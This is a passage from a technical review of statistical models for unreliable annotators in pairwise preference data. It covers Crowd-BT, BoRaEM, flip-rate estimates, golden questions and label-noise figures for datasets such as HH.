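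Neither model describes an annotator who favours one side of the screen. Bugakova, Fedorova and colleagues (2019) point out in *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases* that if items are randomly assigned to sides, Crowd-BT estimates a reliability near 0.5 for someone who always clicks on the left and gets no information from that person's labels. Their alternative, FactorBT, assumes that each annotator follows the Bradley–Terry model with some probability and otherwise responds to irrelevant features such as screen position. If an annotator has no such biases, the second kind of response is a coin toss, and FactorBT reduces to the random-response form of the mixture. That form can represent an annotator who always answers at random, but not one whose labels are usually reversed.

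### Two opposite rankings that fit equally well

Suppose three annotators always agree with one another and a fourth always contradicts them. The labels are equally probable whether the fourth annotator reverses every label or the other three do. Crowd-BT therefore has the same sign ambiguity as the model with a single flip rate. The trust-scaled model has it too, because changing the signs of all the rewards and every α_k leaves its predictions unchanged.

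Requiring every η_k to be above one half would fix the sign of the rewards, as the usual convention does for a single flip rate, but the model could then learn nothing from reversed annotators. To choose between a ranking and its opposite without this constraint, developers can either assume that most annotators are reliable or ask them some questions whose answers are already known.

Chen and colleagues simulated both options. The table gives the percentage of item pairs that each method put in the right order.

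| Average reliability | Bradley–Terry | Crowd-BT, all start at 1 | Crowd-BT, started from known answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | 80.0 | 86.9 | 86.9 |
| 0.50 | 54.2 | 84.9 | 85.0 |
| 0.33 | 17.1 | 10.9 | 89.7 |
| 0.17 | 14.4 | 12.2 | 87.8 |

When the average reliability was 0.33, initializing every annotator's reliability at 1 produced almost exactly the reverse of the correct ranking. Five known-answer questions per annotator were enough to fix this. Five answers give only a rough estimate of one annotator's reliability, but the combined answers from all annotators only need to distinguish the correct ranking from its reverse.

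The result in the second row is partly luck. The ordinary fit put 54.2% of pairs in the right order, and Crowd-BT amplified that slight advantage to 84.9%. The simulated reliabilities were spread evenly around 0.5, so another crowd from the same distribution would have been just as likely to favor the reverse order.

Chen and colleagues also suggest building known-answer questions from the data, using pairs on which more than ten annotators voted and at least 90% agreed. These questions may help measure individual annotators, but they cannot determine the sign, because the agreed answers would be wrong in a mostly reversed crowd.

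Even when most annotators are reliable, whether training recovers the correct rewards can depend on their starting values. Hosseini and colleagues showed this in simulations with three reliable annotators and one reversed one. When all rewards started at zero, the fitted rewards had the right sign in all 200 runs, because the first update weighted every annotator equally. When the rewards started at large random values, only 36% of runs succeeded. The random values favoured some annotators by chance before the labels had any influence, and training then reinforced this bias.

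The experiments also covered every mixture of ten reliable, random and reversed annotators. With zero initialization, about 99% of runs had the right sign when reliable annotators outnumbered reversed ones. When the two groups were the same size, the result was close to chance. When there were more reversed annotators than reliable ones, training settled on the opposite ranking.

In DPO, every margin normally starts at zero because the trained model begins as a copy of the reference model. SimPO and CPO have no reference model, so their initial margins depend on the probabilities the starting model assigns to the two responses.

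Calling an annotator's labels "reversed" assumes that all the annotators are trying to report the same preference. If most annotators like long answers and one consistently likes short ones, both models may treat that person's labels as reversed and count them as evidence for long answers. Hosseini and colleagues warn that inverting a dissenting annotator's labels can override a legitimate minority view. Known-answer questions about facts or obvious errors would help distinguish such a person from someone who has misread the instructions.

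### Results on crowdsourced comparisons

Shejole and colleagues compared the models on two datasets with known true rankings. In FaceAge, 4,091 annotators made 250,249 judgments about which of two people looked older. In the other dataset, collected by Chen and colleagues, 624 annotators made 11,763 judgments about which of two passages was harder to read. HBTL, an earlier method, uses gradient descent to fit the same trust-scaled model as BoRaEM. The table shows the percentage of item pairs that each model put in the right order.

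| Method | FaceAge | Reading passages |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 79.01 | 68.04 |
| FactorBT | 79.16 | 69.47 |
| Crowd-BT | 79.17 | 70.02 |
| HBTL | 79.20 | 69.53 |
| BoRaEM | 79.21 | 69.59 |

On FaceAge, modelling the annotators improved accuracy by at most 0.2 points. The dataset already excluded annotators who failed questions about faces with large age gaps, so few bad annotators remained. Each face also appeared in about 55 comparisons, enough for many errors to average out. The gap of 0.04 points between BoRaEM and Crowd-BT is too small to favour either model.

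On the reading passages, Crowd-BT led the ordinary model by 2.0 points. Chen and colleagues had found a similar lead of 1.6 points on a slightly larger version of the data. They also tried taking a majority vote on each pair before fitting the rewards, but this did worse than the ordinary model. Even the worst of the four annotator models gained 1.4 points, so most of the available gain came from modelling the annotators at all.

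BoRaEM's clearest advantage is speed. It took 6.6 seconds on FaceAge, compared with 138 for Crowd-BT. BoRaEM introduces a hidden variable for each comparison that turns the log-likelihood into a quadratic function, so each update has an exact formula. Unlike the hidden variable in RE-PO, this one is a mathematical device and doesn't represent whether a label is correct.

Shejole and colleagues added artificial bad annotators to FaceAge. Some clicked at random, some always chose the same side and some deliberately reversed their answers. As the share of bad annotators rose to 44%, the ordinary model's accuracy dropped substantially. BoRaEM and HBTL were the most robust, followed by Crowd-BT and FactorBT. Because the bad annotators were always a minority, the rewards were not at risk of changing sign.

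This test also gives little evidence about which likelihood is more realistic, because both models can represent random and fully reversed annotators, and both fit an annotator who always picks the same side as random. A more informative test would add annotators who flip 20% of their labels regardless of the pair, and others who make all their mistakes on close pairs.

### Training agents with unreliable annotators

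Hosseini and colleagues tested whether better estimates of annotators lead to better behaviour in simulated robots. They trained the robots with four artificial annotators, each of which compared a separate set of clips. Their baseline was PEBBLE, which learns a reward from comparisons while it trains the agent and treats all labels alike. They also tested RIME, which filters out suspicious comparisons, and MCP, which blends comparisons to dilute the corrupted ones.

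With three reliable annotators and one reversed one, TriTrust-PBRL succeeded about 85% of the time on Sweep-Into, a robot-arm task. RIME reached about half that rate, and PEBBLE and MCP stayed near zero. An agent trained on the true reward reached 100%. On Cheetah-Run, a locomotion task, TriTrust-PBRL achieved a return of about 800, compared with 570 for the best alternative. Replacing the reversed annotator with a random one narrowed the gaps.

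A reversed annotator can be more useful than a random one. On another locomotion task, Walker-Walk, the researchers used five annotators and only 500 comparisons. The average return was 533 with two reliable annotators, two random and one reversed, and 263 when a third random annotator replaced the reversed one. Each average is over five runs, and the difference disappeared with 3,000 comparisons.

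PEBBLE, RIME and MCP ignore who produced each label, so beating them shows that modelling annotators helps, but not that the trust-scaled model in particular does. On Walker-Walk, TriTrust-PBRL was also compared directly with the flip model, using two reliable annotators, two random ones and one reversed one. TriTrust-PBRL held a return of roughly 950. The flip model learned more slowly, levelled off around 850 and fell to about 700 near the end.

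The likelihood is probably not the reason, because both models can represent these five annotators exactly. To stabilise training, TriTrust-PBRL also limits the size of each α_k, rescales them so that the largest is always 1, and gives annotators with a small α_k less weight in the reward update. Without this lower weighting, its return levelled off at about 550, well below the flip model's. The comparison therefore favours TriTrust-PBRL, and the flip model might benefit from similar stabilisation.

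One of their simulations included an annotator of the kind Crowd-BT assumes, who reversed a random 25% of labels. Alongside three reliable annotators, the trust-scaled model found the right sign in every run and gave the unreliable annotator a mildly positive α. When that annotator reversed 50% of labels, α was near zero. The model's α estimates were therefore sensible even though its error model was wrong, but these tests did not measure the effect on clear pairs.

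### What the theorems cover

Even one pair can show how reliable two annotators are relative to each other. Under the flip model, the share of annotator k's records that favour the better response minus the share that favour the worse one is (2η_k − 1) tanh(z/2). If, over many records, one annotator favours A 80% of the time and another 65%, these differences are 0.6 and 0.3, so 2η − 1 must be twice as large for the first. Reliabilities of 1 and 0.75 fit, and so do 0.9 and 0.7 with a larger margin. Distinguishing between these fits requires several linked pairs and relies on the curvature of the logistic function, as it does with a single flip rate.

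In the trust-scaled model, data cannot determine the scale of the rewards, because doubling every reward and halving every α_k leaves all the products α_k z unchanged. Hosseini and colleagues prove that only the scale, the sign and an added constant are ambiguous if the comparisons link all the items and a chain of shared, untied pairs links all the annotators. Their robot experiments do not meet the condition on annotators, because no two annotators judged the same pair. Only the reward network links the annotators in those experiments, and the theorem does not cover that kind of link.

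Identifiability does not guarantee that an algorithm will find the right answer. Chen and colleagues prove no such guarantee for Crowd-BT, and Shejole and colleagues prove only a limited theorem about BoRaEM. Each round of EM maximizes a simpler objective in place of the likelihood, and the theorem bounds how far any local optimum of that objective can be from its global optimum. A standard argument then shows that the likelihood rises from round to round and that the algorithm approaches a stationary point, where small changes bring no improvement. The theorem does not guarantee that this point is the best fit or that its rewards are close to the true ones.

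Its assumptions are also far from practice. Rewards must lie between −0.1 and 0.1, so even on the clearest pair annotators would choose the better response only 55% of the time. The number of comparisons must be at least on the order of the number of annotators times the number of items. For FaceAge this product is 37 million, about 150 times the size of the dataset, and the theorem multiplies it by another factor that is very large when high precision is required.

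The theorem also requires that no annotator's comparisons form a loop. An annotator who judges K items without a loop can compare at most K − 1 different pairs, so the whole crowd cannot supply as many different comparisons as the theorem requires. The theorem therefore does not explain BoRaEM's good results on real data.

The sign needs separate treatment here too. In one set of simulations, Shejole and colleagues drew each α_k uniformly between −1 and 1, so a majority rule would pick the wrong sign in about half of the crowds, yet they report high accuracy. They also report the same accuracy whether every α_k starts at a positive value or at its negative, although by symmetry the negative start should reverse the ranking. Something else in their procedure must fix the sign, but they do not explain what.

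### Annotators with few labels

Separate rates help only if each annotator provides enough labels. Shejole and colleagues kept the total at 25,000 simulated comparisons and raised the number of annotators from 500 to 8,000, which cut the labels per annotator from 50 to about 3. All the methods became less accurate, and Crowd-BT declined much faster than BoRaEM. The simulated choices followed BoRaEM's model, which gave BoRaEM an advantage.

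In simulations with 500 annotators, none of them reversed, the ordinary Bradley–Terry model did better than BoRaEM, HBTL and Crowd-BT when labels were scarce. With as few as four labels from each annotator, estimating 500 reliabilities added more error than it removed.

The estimates for individual annotators can also look more certain than they are. On the reading passages, where annotators averaged 20 labels each, Crowd-BT gave about half of them a reliability of exactly 1. If the model allowed values above 1, chance alone would push the estimate for someone who never flips a label above 1 roughly half the time, but the model caps those estimates at 1. The result is therefore compatible with a crowd in which almost nobody flipped labels, and it does not separate perfect annotators from imperfect ones.

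Partial pooling is a compromise between one shared flip rate and fully separate ones. It pulls each annotator's estimate towards the crowd's average, and pulls harder when the annotator has few labels. Suppose annotators' true reliabilities average 0.9, with a standard deviation of 0.05. If developers could check every label, an annotator's observed accuracy over 20 labels would have a standard error of 0.067, and the best estimate would move 36% of the way from the crowd's average to the annotator's own score. With 200 labels, it would move 85% of the way. When developers must also estimate the rewards from the same labels, each label provides less information about the annotator, so the pull towards the average should be stronger.

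Chen and colleagues use a fixed version of this idea in a second form of Crowd-BT, which updates its estimates after every label. This form gives each η_k a Beta prior. In one simulation they used Beta(10, 1), which acts like 11 earlier labels, 10 of them correct. With this prior, an annotator with 3 correct labels out of 5 gets an estimate of 0.81 instead of 0.60, and one with 24 correct out of 40 gets 0.67 instead of 0.60. Because this form tracks the uncertainty in its estimates, it can also select which annotator should label which pair. On the reading passages, it reached 90% of the best accuracy with about 400 labels, compared with 2,150 with random selection.

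BoRaEM's prior pulls each α_k towards zero, so the model treats an unknown annotator as someone who clicks at random. After one label that agrees with a reward margin of 1, the estimate of α_k is 0.40, and after five such labels it is 1.18. Without the prior, both estimates would be infinite. The prior is useful when many annotators are spammers, but it underestimates the reliability of new annotators when most of the crowd is careful.

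RE-PO has no prior, but its gradual updates have a similar effect. Each batch moves η_k a tenth of the way to the batch's estimate, so after five updates the starting value still has a weight of 59%. Estimates for annotators with few labels therefore stay near the starting value, which may be why the estimates on MultiPref depended on that value. The same rule reduces the weight of old labels, so the estimate for a prolific annotator depends mainly on the last few dozen batches that included that person's labels. It therefore stays noisy however many labels there are.

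A strong prior also makes bad annotators harder to detect. With Beta(10, 1), the estimated reliability of someone who clicks at random takes 34 labels to fall to 0.6, even if developers can check every label. Chen and colleagues allowed each annotator at most 40 labels on the reading passages, so with this prior most random clickers would have kept much of their influence. Developers who expect a few spammers among many careful annotators could use a prior with two peaks, one near 0.5 and one near 1, so that a run of bad labels quickly moves an annotator's estimate from the higher peak to the lower one.

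## Flip rates estimated on real labels

With real labels, nobody can check an estimated flip rate against the true rate. An estimator treats contradictions that the fitted rewards and the Bradley–Terry curve don't explain as flips, so the estimate depends on the reward model as well as on the annotators. Published figures for preference data range from about 5% to 25%, but most of them do not measure flips.

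### Experts comparing crystals

After testing their estimator on computed labels, Okabe and colleagues applied it to 3,504 choices by researchers in materials science and condensed-matter physics. For each choice, an expert saw two crystals side by side and judged which had the flatter energy band near the Fermi level, the energy up to which electrons fill the bands. The estimated flip rate ε was 0.050, with a 95% interval from 0.008 to 0.092. This corresponds to about 175 flipped labels, with an interval from 28 to 322.

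The central value equals the rate that *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* assumed in 2017, but the interval is so wide that this may be a coincidence. The approximate margin used in Diffusion-DPO gives 0.200 on the same expert labels, and it gave 0.211 on computed labels without any flips. Taken alone, the 0.200 estimate is about what we would expect if the experts' labels contained no flips.

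A second set of votes provides a check that doesn't need a reward model. Ten experts judged the same 200 comparisons, and pairs of experts agreed 86.5% of the time on average. Flips alone make two people disagree at a rate of 2ε(1 − ε), and differences of opinion can only add to this. The observed 13.5% disagreement therefore implies an average flip rate of no more than about 0.07. This limit is rough because a fifth of the votes were ties, but a flip rate of 0.2 would have produced at least 32% disagreement.

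Label quality may still have been uneven. Okabe and colleagues applied quality control to 1,172 of the 3,504 votes, excluding one expert who often disagreed with the others. A reward trained on those votes alone steered the crystal generator to structures that a blinded rater preferred in 65% of decisive comparisons, compared with 55% for a reward trained on all 3,504. The intervals overlap, but if every vote had the same small chance of being flipped, training on three times as many votes should have helped.

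### Is disagreement with a score random?

Okabe and colleagues also compared the votes with a bandwidth score, a formula that measures the width of the flattest band near the Fermi level. The experts contradicted the score in 21% of their votes, and the researchers argue that a 5% rate of mistaken labels cannot explain this. Undoing the flips would lower the disagreement only to about 18%, which supports their argument. But that 18% could still be ordinary upsets on close pairs, which the flip rate excludes by definition, so the researchers needed a separate test to show that the experts share a criterion of their own.

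Suppose two experts contradict the score independently, at rates e₁ and e₂. They disagree with each other whenever exactly one of them contradicts it, which happens at the rate

e₁(1 − e₂) + e₂(1 − e₁)

Two experts who each independently contradict the score 20% of the time would disagree with each other on 32% of comparisons. If they follow a shared criterion, they contradict the score on the same comparisons and disagree less often. Of the 45 pairs among ten experts, 44 disagreed less often than predicted for independent experts.

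That count is weaker evidence than it looks, because variation in difficulty alone can produce it. Suppose experts never contradict the score on half of the comparisons and contradict it 40% of the time on the other half. Each expert's overall rate is still 20%, but two experts disagree on only 24% of comparisons, even though they share no criterion. The 45 pairs are also drawn from the same ten people, so one unusual expert affects nine pairs.

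Okabe and colleagues therefore grouped the comparisons by how far apart the two scores were, made the prediction within each group, and measured the average gap between predicted and observed disagreement. With ten groups, the gap was 0.075. They then simulated experts who find some comparisons hard but share no criterion, so difficulty could lower agreement with the score to 50% but no further. The simulated gap averaged 0.036, with a standard deviation of 0.006, and never reached 0.075 in 400 runs. However, a count of 44 pairs occurred in 4 to 9% of runs, so they base their argument on the size of the gap.

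The pattern is clearest in six comparisons where each had at least eight experts who chose a side, and at most 20% of their votes agreed with the score. The simulations produced 0.48 such comparisons on average and never more than four.

The experts' shared criterion is not necessarily better than the bandwidth score. The experts saw the bands within 0.4 electronvolts of the Fermi level, while the score uses only those within 0.2, so the display may explain part of the disagreement. Whether or not it does, independent flips cannot produce that disagreement. A reward network trained on the votes can learn the shared criterion, and the estimator then no longer counts it as error. If the researchers had used the bandwidth score as the reward, much of that 21% would have looked like flips.

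### Language models that may toss a coin

The opposite problem arises when the reward model is too simple for the preferences behind the labels. Chawla and colleagues studied this using choices from seven open-weight language models. Each model compared every pair among 50 items in each of four tasks: US cities by population, isotopes by half-life, jokes by funniness, and people in moral dilemmas where a runaway car must hit one of the two. The researchers varied the wording and showed each pair in both orders, so that a habit of choosing the first option would not look like a preference.

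Their likelihood is the coin-toss form of the mixture, but they do not report the fitted coin shares for the real choices, so the study has no flip rate to compare with the experts' 0.050. They do test whether one set of rewards plus a coin toss can describe the choices.

Under the mixture likelihood, the probability of a recorded preference rises with the reward margin. So if A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, A must beat C at least as often as the larger of those two rates. This holds with or without flips, and for any other rising curve. Chawla and colleagues found larger violations than sampling error would produce in nearly every combination of model and task, even within a single wording and order. For example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman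 rather than the athlete.

They then allowed up to five orderings, each with its own rewards and coin share, and assumed that the model picks one at random before each answer. In 19 of the 28 combinations, the fit put weight on more than one ordering, though four of those fits converged poorly. On pairs left out of the fit, several orderings usually predicted the choices at least as well as one ordering with a coin. The gains were largest on half-lives and moral dilemmas.

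Opposing preferences can produce the same likelihood as flipped labels. Suppose 90% of choices follow one set of rewards and 10% follow its exact reverse. If p is the probability of a recorded choice under the first set, its overall probability is 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p), which is the mixture likelihood with ε = 0.1. Fitting a single set of rewards would therefore give an estimated flip rate of 10% even though no label was a mistake, and more data would not correct it.

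Human answers to the moral dilemmas come close to this case. In the fit by Chawla and colleagues, 59% of choices follow an ordering that protects children and pregnant women, 26% follow one that largely inverts it and protects doctors and executives, and the remaining 15% follow a third ordering. If the second ordering were an exact reversal of the first, and the third contradicted the first on half of all pairs, 33.5% of choices would contradict the main ordering. On clear dilemmas, nearly all of these could be counted as flips in a single-ordering fit.

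Mistakes about one item can have a similar effect. Denver is the 19th largest US city by population, but for DeepSeek-R1 14B, two orderings with a combined weight of 41% place it third, and the ordering with the most weight places it 41st. A model with one ordering can give Denver only one rank, so it has to treat many of the comparisons that involve Denver as noise, though the confusion concerns only one city.

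Some fits settled on one ordering even though the choices broke the rule badly. The fit for OLMo 3 7B on half-lives did this, although its violations were among the largest in the study. With only one ordering, a fit can account for inconsistent choices only through smaller margins or a larger coin share. Adding orderings can instead make the estimated coin share too low. This happened consistently on simulated data with five orderings, perhaps because the fit used the extra orderings to explain some of the real coin tosses.

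### Questions with known answers

Developers can avoid these problems by asking annotators questions with known answers, like the "free trials" in perception research. The share of wrong answers is then an estimate of the flip rate that doesn't depend on fitted rewards.

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) studied golden questions for preference data in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*. One of their models again has the coin-toss form of the mixture, in which the annotator follows the true choice probabilities when committed and picks at random when careless.

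They want a golden question to have a nearly certain answer. It should also look like an ordinary question, because annotators who recognise the test questions can pay attention only to those. To find candidates, they take the pairs on which an existing reward model is most confident, and they suggest that human experts filter the list. The reward model helps choose the questions but is not used to score the annotators.

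In a trial on Prolific, a website that recruits paid participants, 90 annotators each picked the safer response in nine pairs, two of which were golden questions. Half the annotators saw golden questions that included an explicit instruction, such as to select the first response. Everyone could earn a bonus by answering both golden questions correctly. The table gives accuracy on the other seven pairs.

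| Type of golden question | Annotators who got both right | Annotators who missed at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Looks like an ordinary question | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| Contains an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% |

The ordinary-looking questions separated careful from careless annotators better, but with 45 people per condition, the difference between the two types of question could be due to chance. Liu and colleagues do not convert the results into lapse rates, and two questions per person would be too few to estimate them. Someone who clicks at random gets both right a quarter of the time, and someone with a flip rate of 0.05 misses at least one about a tenth of the time.

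The other seven pairs also had fairly clear answers, so their error rates, 7.8% and 18.9% for the ordinary-looking version, are rough upper limits on the two groups' flip rates. Some of those errors may be honest disagreement about which response is safer.

A usable measurement would need more golden questions. With 20 per person, the standard error for one annotator with a flip rate of 0.05 is also about 0.05. Pooling 90 such annotators reduces it to 0.005, so measuring a crowd's average rate takes far fewer questions per person than grading individuals.

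The result also depends on how the annotators are paid. In the economic model that Liu and colleagues analyse, annotators give the task as little attention as they can without risking the bonus, so a lapse rate measured under one payment scheme may not hold under another.

### Asking the same question twice

Repeated labels make it possible to estimate the flip rate without knowing the correct answers. If an annotator has a stable preference and judges the same pair again after forgetting the first answer, an upset that reflects personal taste will recur, but an accidental flip usually will not. The two answers then differ at a rate of 2ε(1 − ε), which is 9.5% for a flip rate ε of 0.05.

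Okabe and colleagues repeated some comparisons in this way when they evaluated their crystal generator. The blinded rater made the same choice both times on every repeated comparison, which suggests a low flip rate for that person. But the rater was one of the paper's authors and was probably more careful than a typical paid annotator.

Answers can be unstable for reasons other than slips. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that people often answer without holding an opinion, or form one on the spot from cues in the question. In two preference datasets, they found that inconsistency was systematic rather than random and pushed answers in a particular direction. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale.

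These figures cast doubt on the assumption that errors are symmetric. A mixture with one flip rate would treat a consistent bias towards "harmful" as part of the preference. The figures are not flip rates, though, because they concern judgments of harm and because removing annotators also changes whose opinions are included.

Asking annotators to confirm their recorded choices is a poor substitute for a blind repeat. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, secretly swapped people's choices between two texts, and 91% of the swaps went unnoticed, so annotators could just as easily confirm a reversed label.

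Developers also cannot infer the flip rate from a reward model's accuracy. Wu had to corrupt between one sixth and one third of labels to halve the reward signal, while ordinary pairwise accuracy barely changed. This range roughly fits the flip model, in which flips multiply small margins by 1 − 2ε, so a flip rate of 0.25 halves them.

### Public preference datasets

Estimates are much higher for Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues (HH), one of the most widely used preference datasets. Fujisawa and colleagues trained the language model Phi-2 on the unmodified data with Hölder-DPO and estimated that about 25% of it was contaminated, the highest share among the three datasets they examined.

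Ordinary upsets could account for much of this estimate, because the Hölder-DPO formula also counts them as contamination. Suppose a quarter of the pairs have an obvious winner, the rest are ties, and the model's choice probabilities are all exact. With the default setting of γ = 2, the formula then gives 0.20 even though no label is flipped.

The examples that the method removed support the same conclusion. Fujisawa and colleagues inspected them and found many prompts that a model should refuse, where both responses supplied the harmful information. Annotators had no good option there, and their rankings were inconsistent. Removing these labels improved the trained models under every loss tested, so the method does find unhelpful data, though unhelpful labels are not necessarily reversed.

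*RLTHF* (2025), which describes a method for directing human labelling to the hardest pairs, reports a similar figure. A model's preferences differed from 25% of the labels in HH and 20% of those in TL;DR, a dataset of summary comparisons. The researchers reversed these labels and treated the result as the ground truth. Training on the reversed labels gave better win rates than training on the originals, though it partly copies the model's own ranking.

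The share of labels that a reward model contradicts generally differs from the flip rate ε. Even a perfect model contradicts a share ε + (1 − 2ε)u of the labels, where u is the share of choices that favour the lower-reward response before any flips. A contradiction rate of 25% fits a flip rate of 5% if u is about 22%, or a flip rate of zero if u is 25%. Both values of u are ordinary for Bradley–Terry choices.

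The table sets these figures beside the assumed 5%.

| Source | Labels | Rate | What the number measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* | Robot and Atari clips | 5% | Flips, but assumed |
| Okabe and colleagues | Crystal experts | 5% (0.8–9.2%) | Flips, given the fitted reward and a logistic curve |
| Chowdhury and colleagues | HH | 10% | The setting with the best accuracy, and the lowest they tried |
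| Fujisawa and colleagues | HH | about 25% | Labels that fit the model badly, including upsets |
| *RLTHF* | HH | 25% | Disagreement with a model |
| *RLTHF* | TL;DR | 20% | Disagreement with a model |

Only the estimate by Okabe and colleagues both uses the flip model and learns the rate from the labels. Those labels came from trained scientists judging band diagrams, not from crowdworkers reading chatbot answers. The annotator reliabilities that RE-PO learned on MultiPref also follow the definition, but they depended on their starting value.

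Another result limits how much of the 25% could be flips. While choosing golden questions, Liu and colleagues checked a reward model against the labels in the test or validation splits of six preference datasets, including HH. On the 10% of pairs where the model was most confident, it matched more than 90% of the labels in most of the datasets. If a quarter of all labels had been flipped at random, no model could match more than about 75% of the labels on pairs chosen without looking at those labels. In the datasets where accuracy passed 90%, the flip rate therefore cannot be a uniform 0.25, and it is below about 10% on the most confident pairs. Flips could still be more common on the harder pairs, where they are difficult to tell from upsets.
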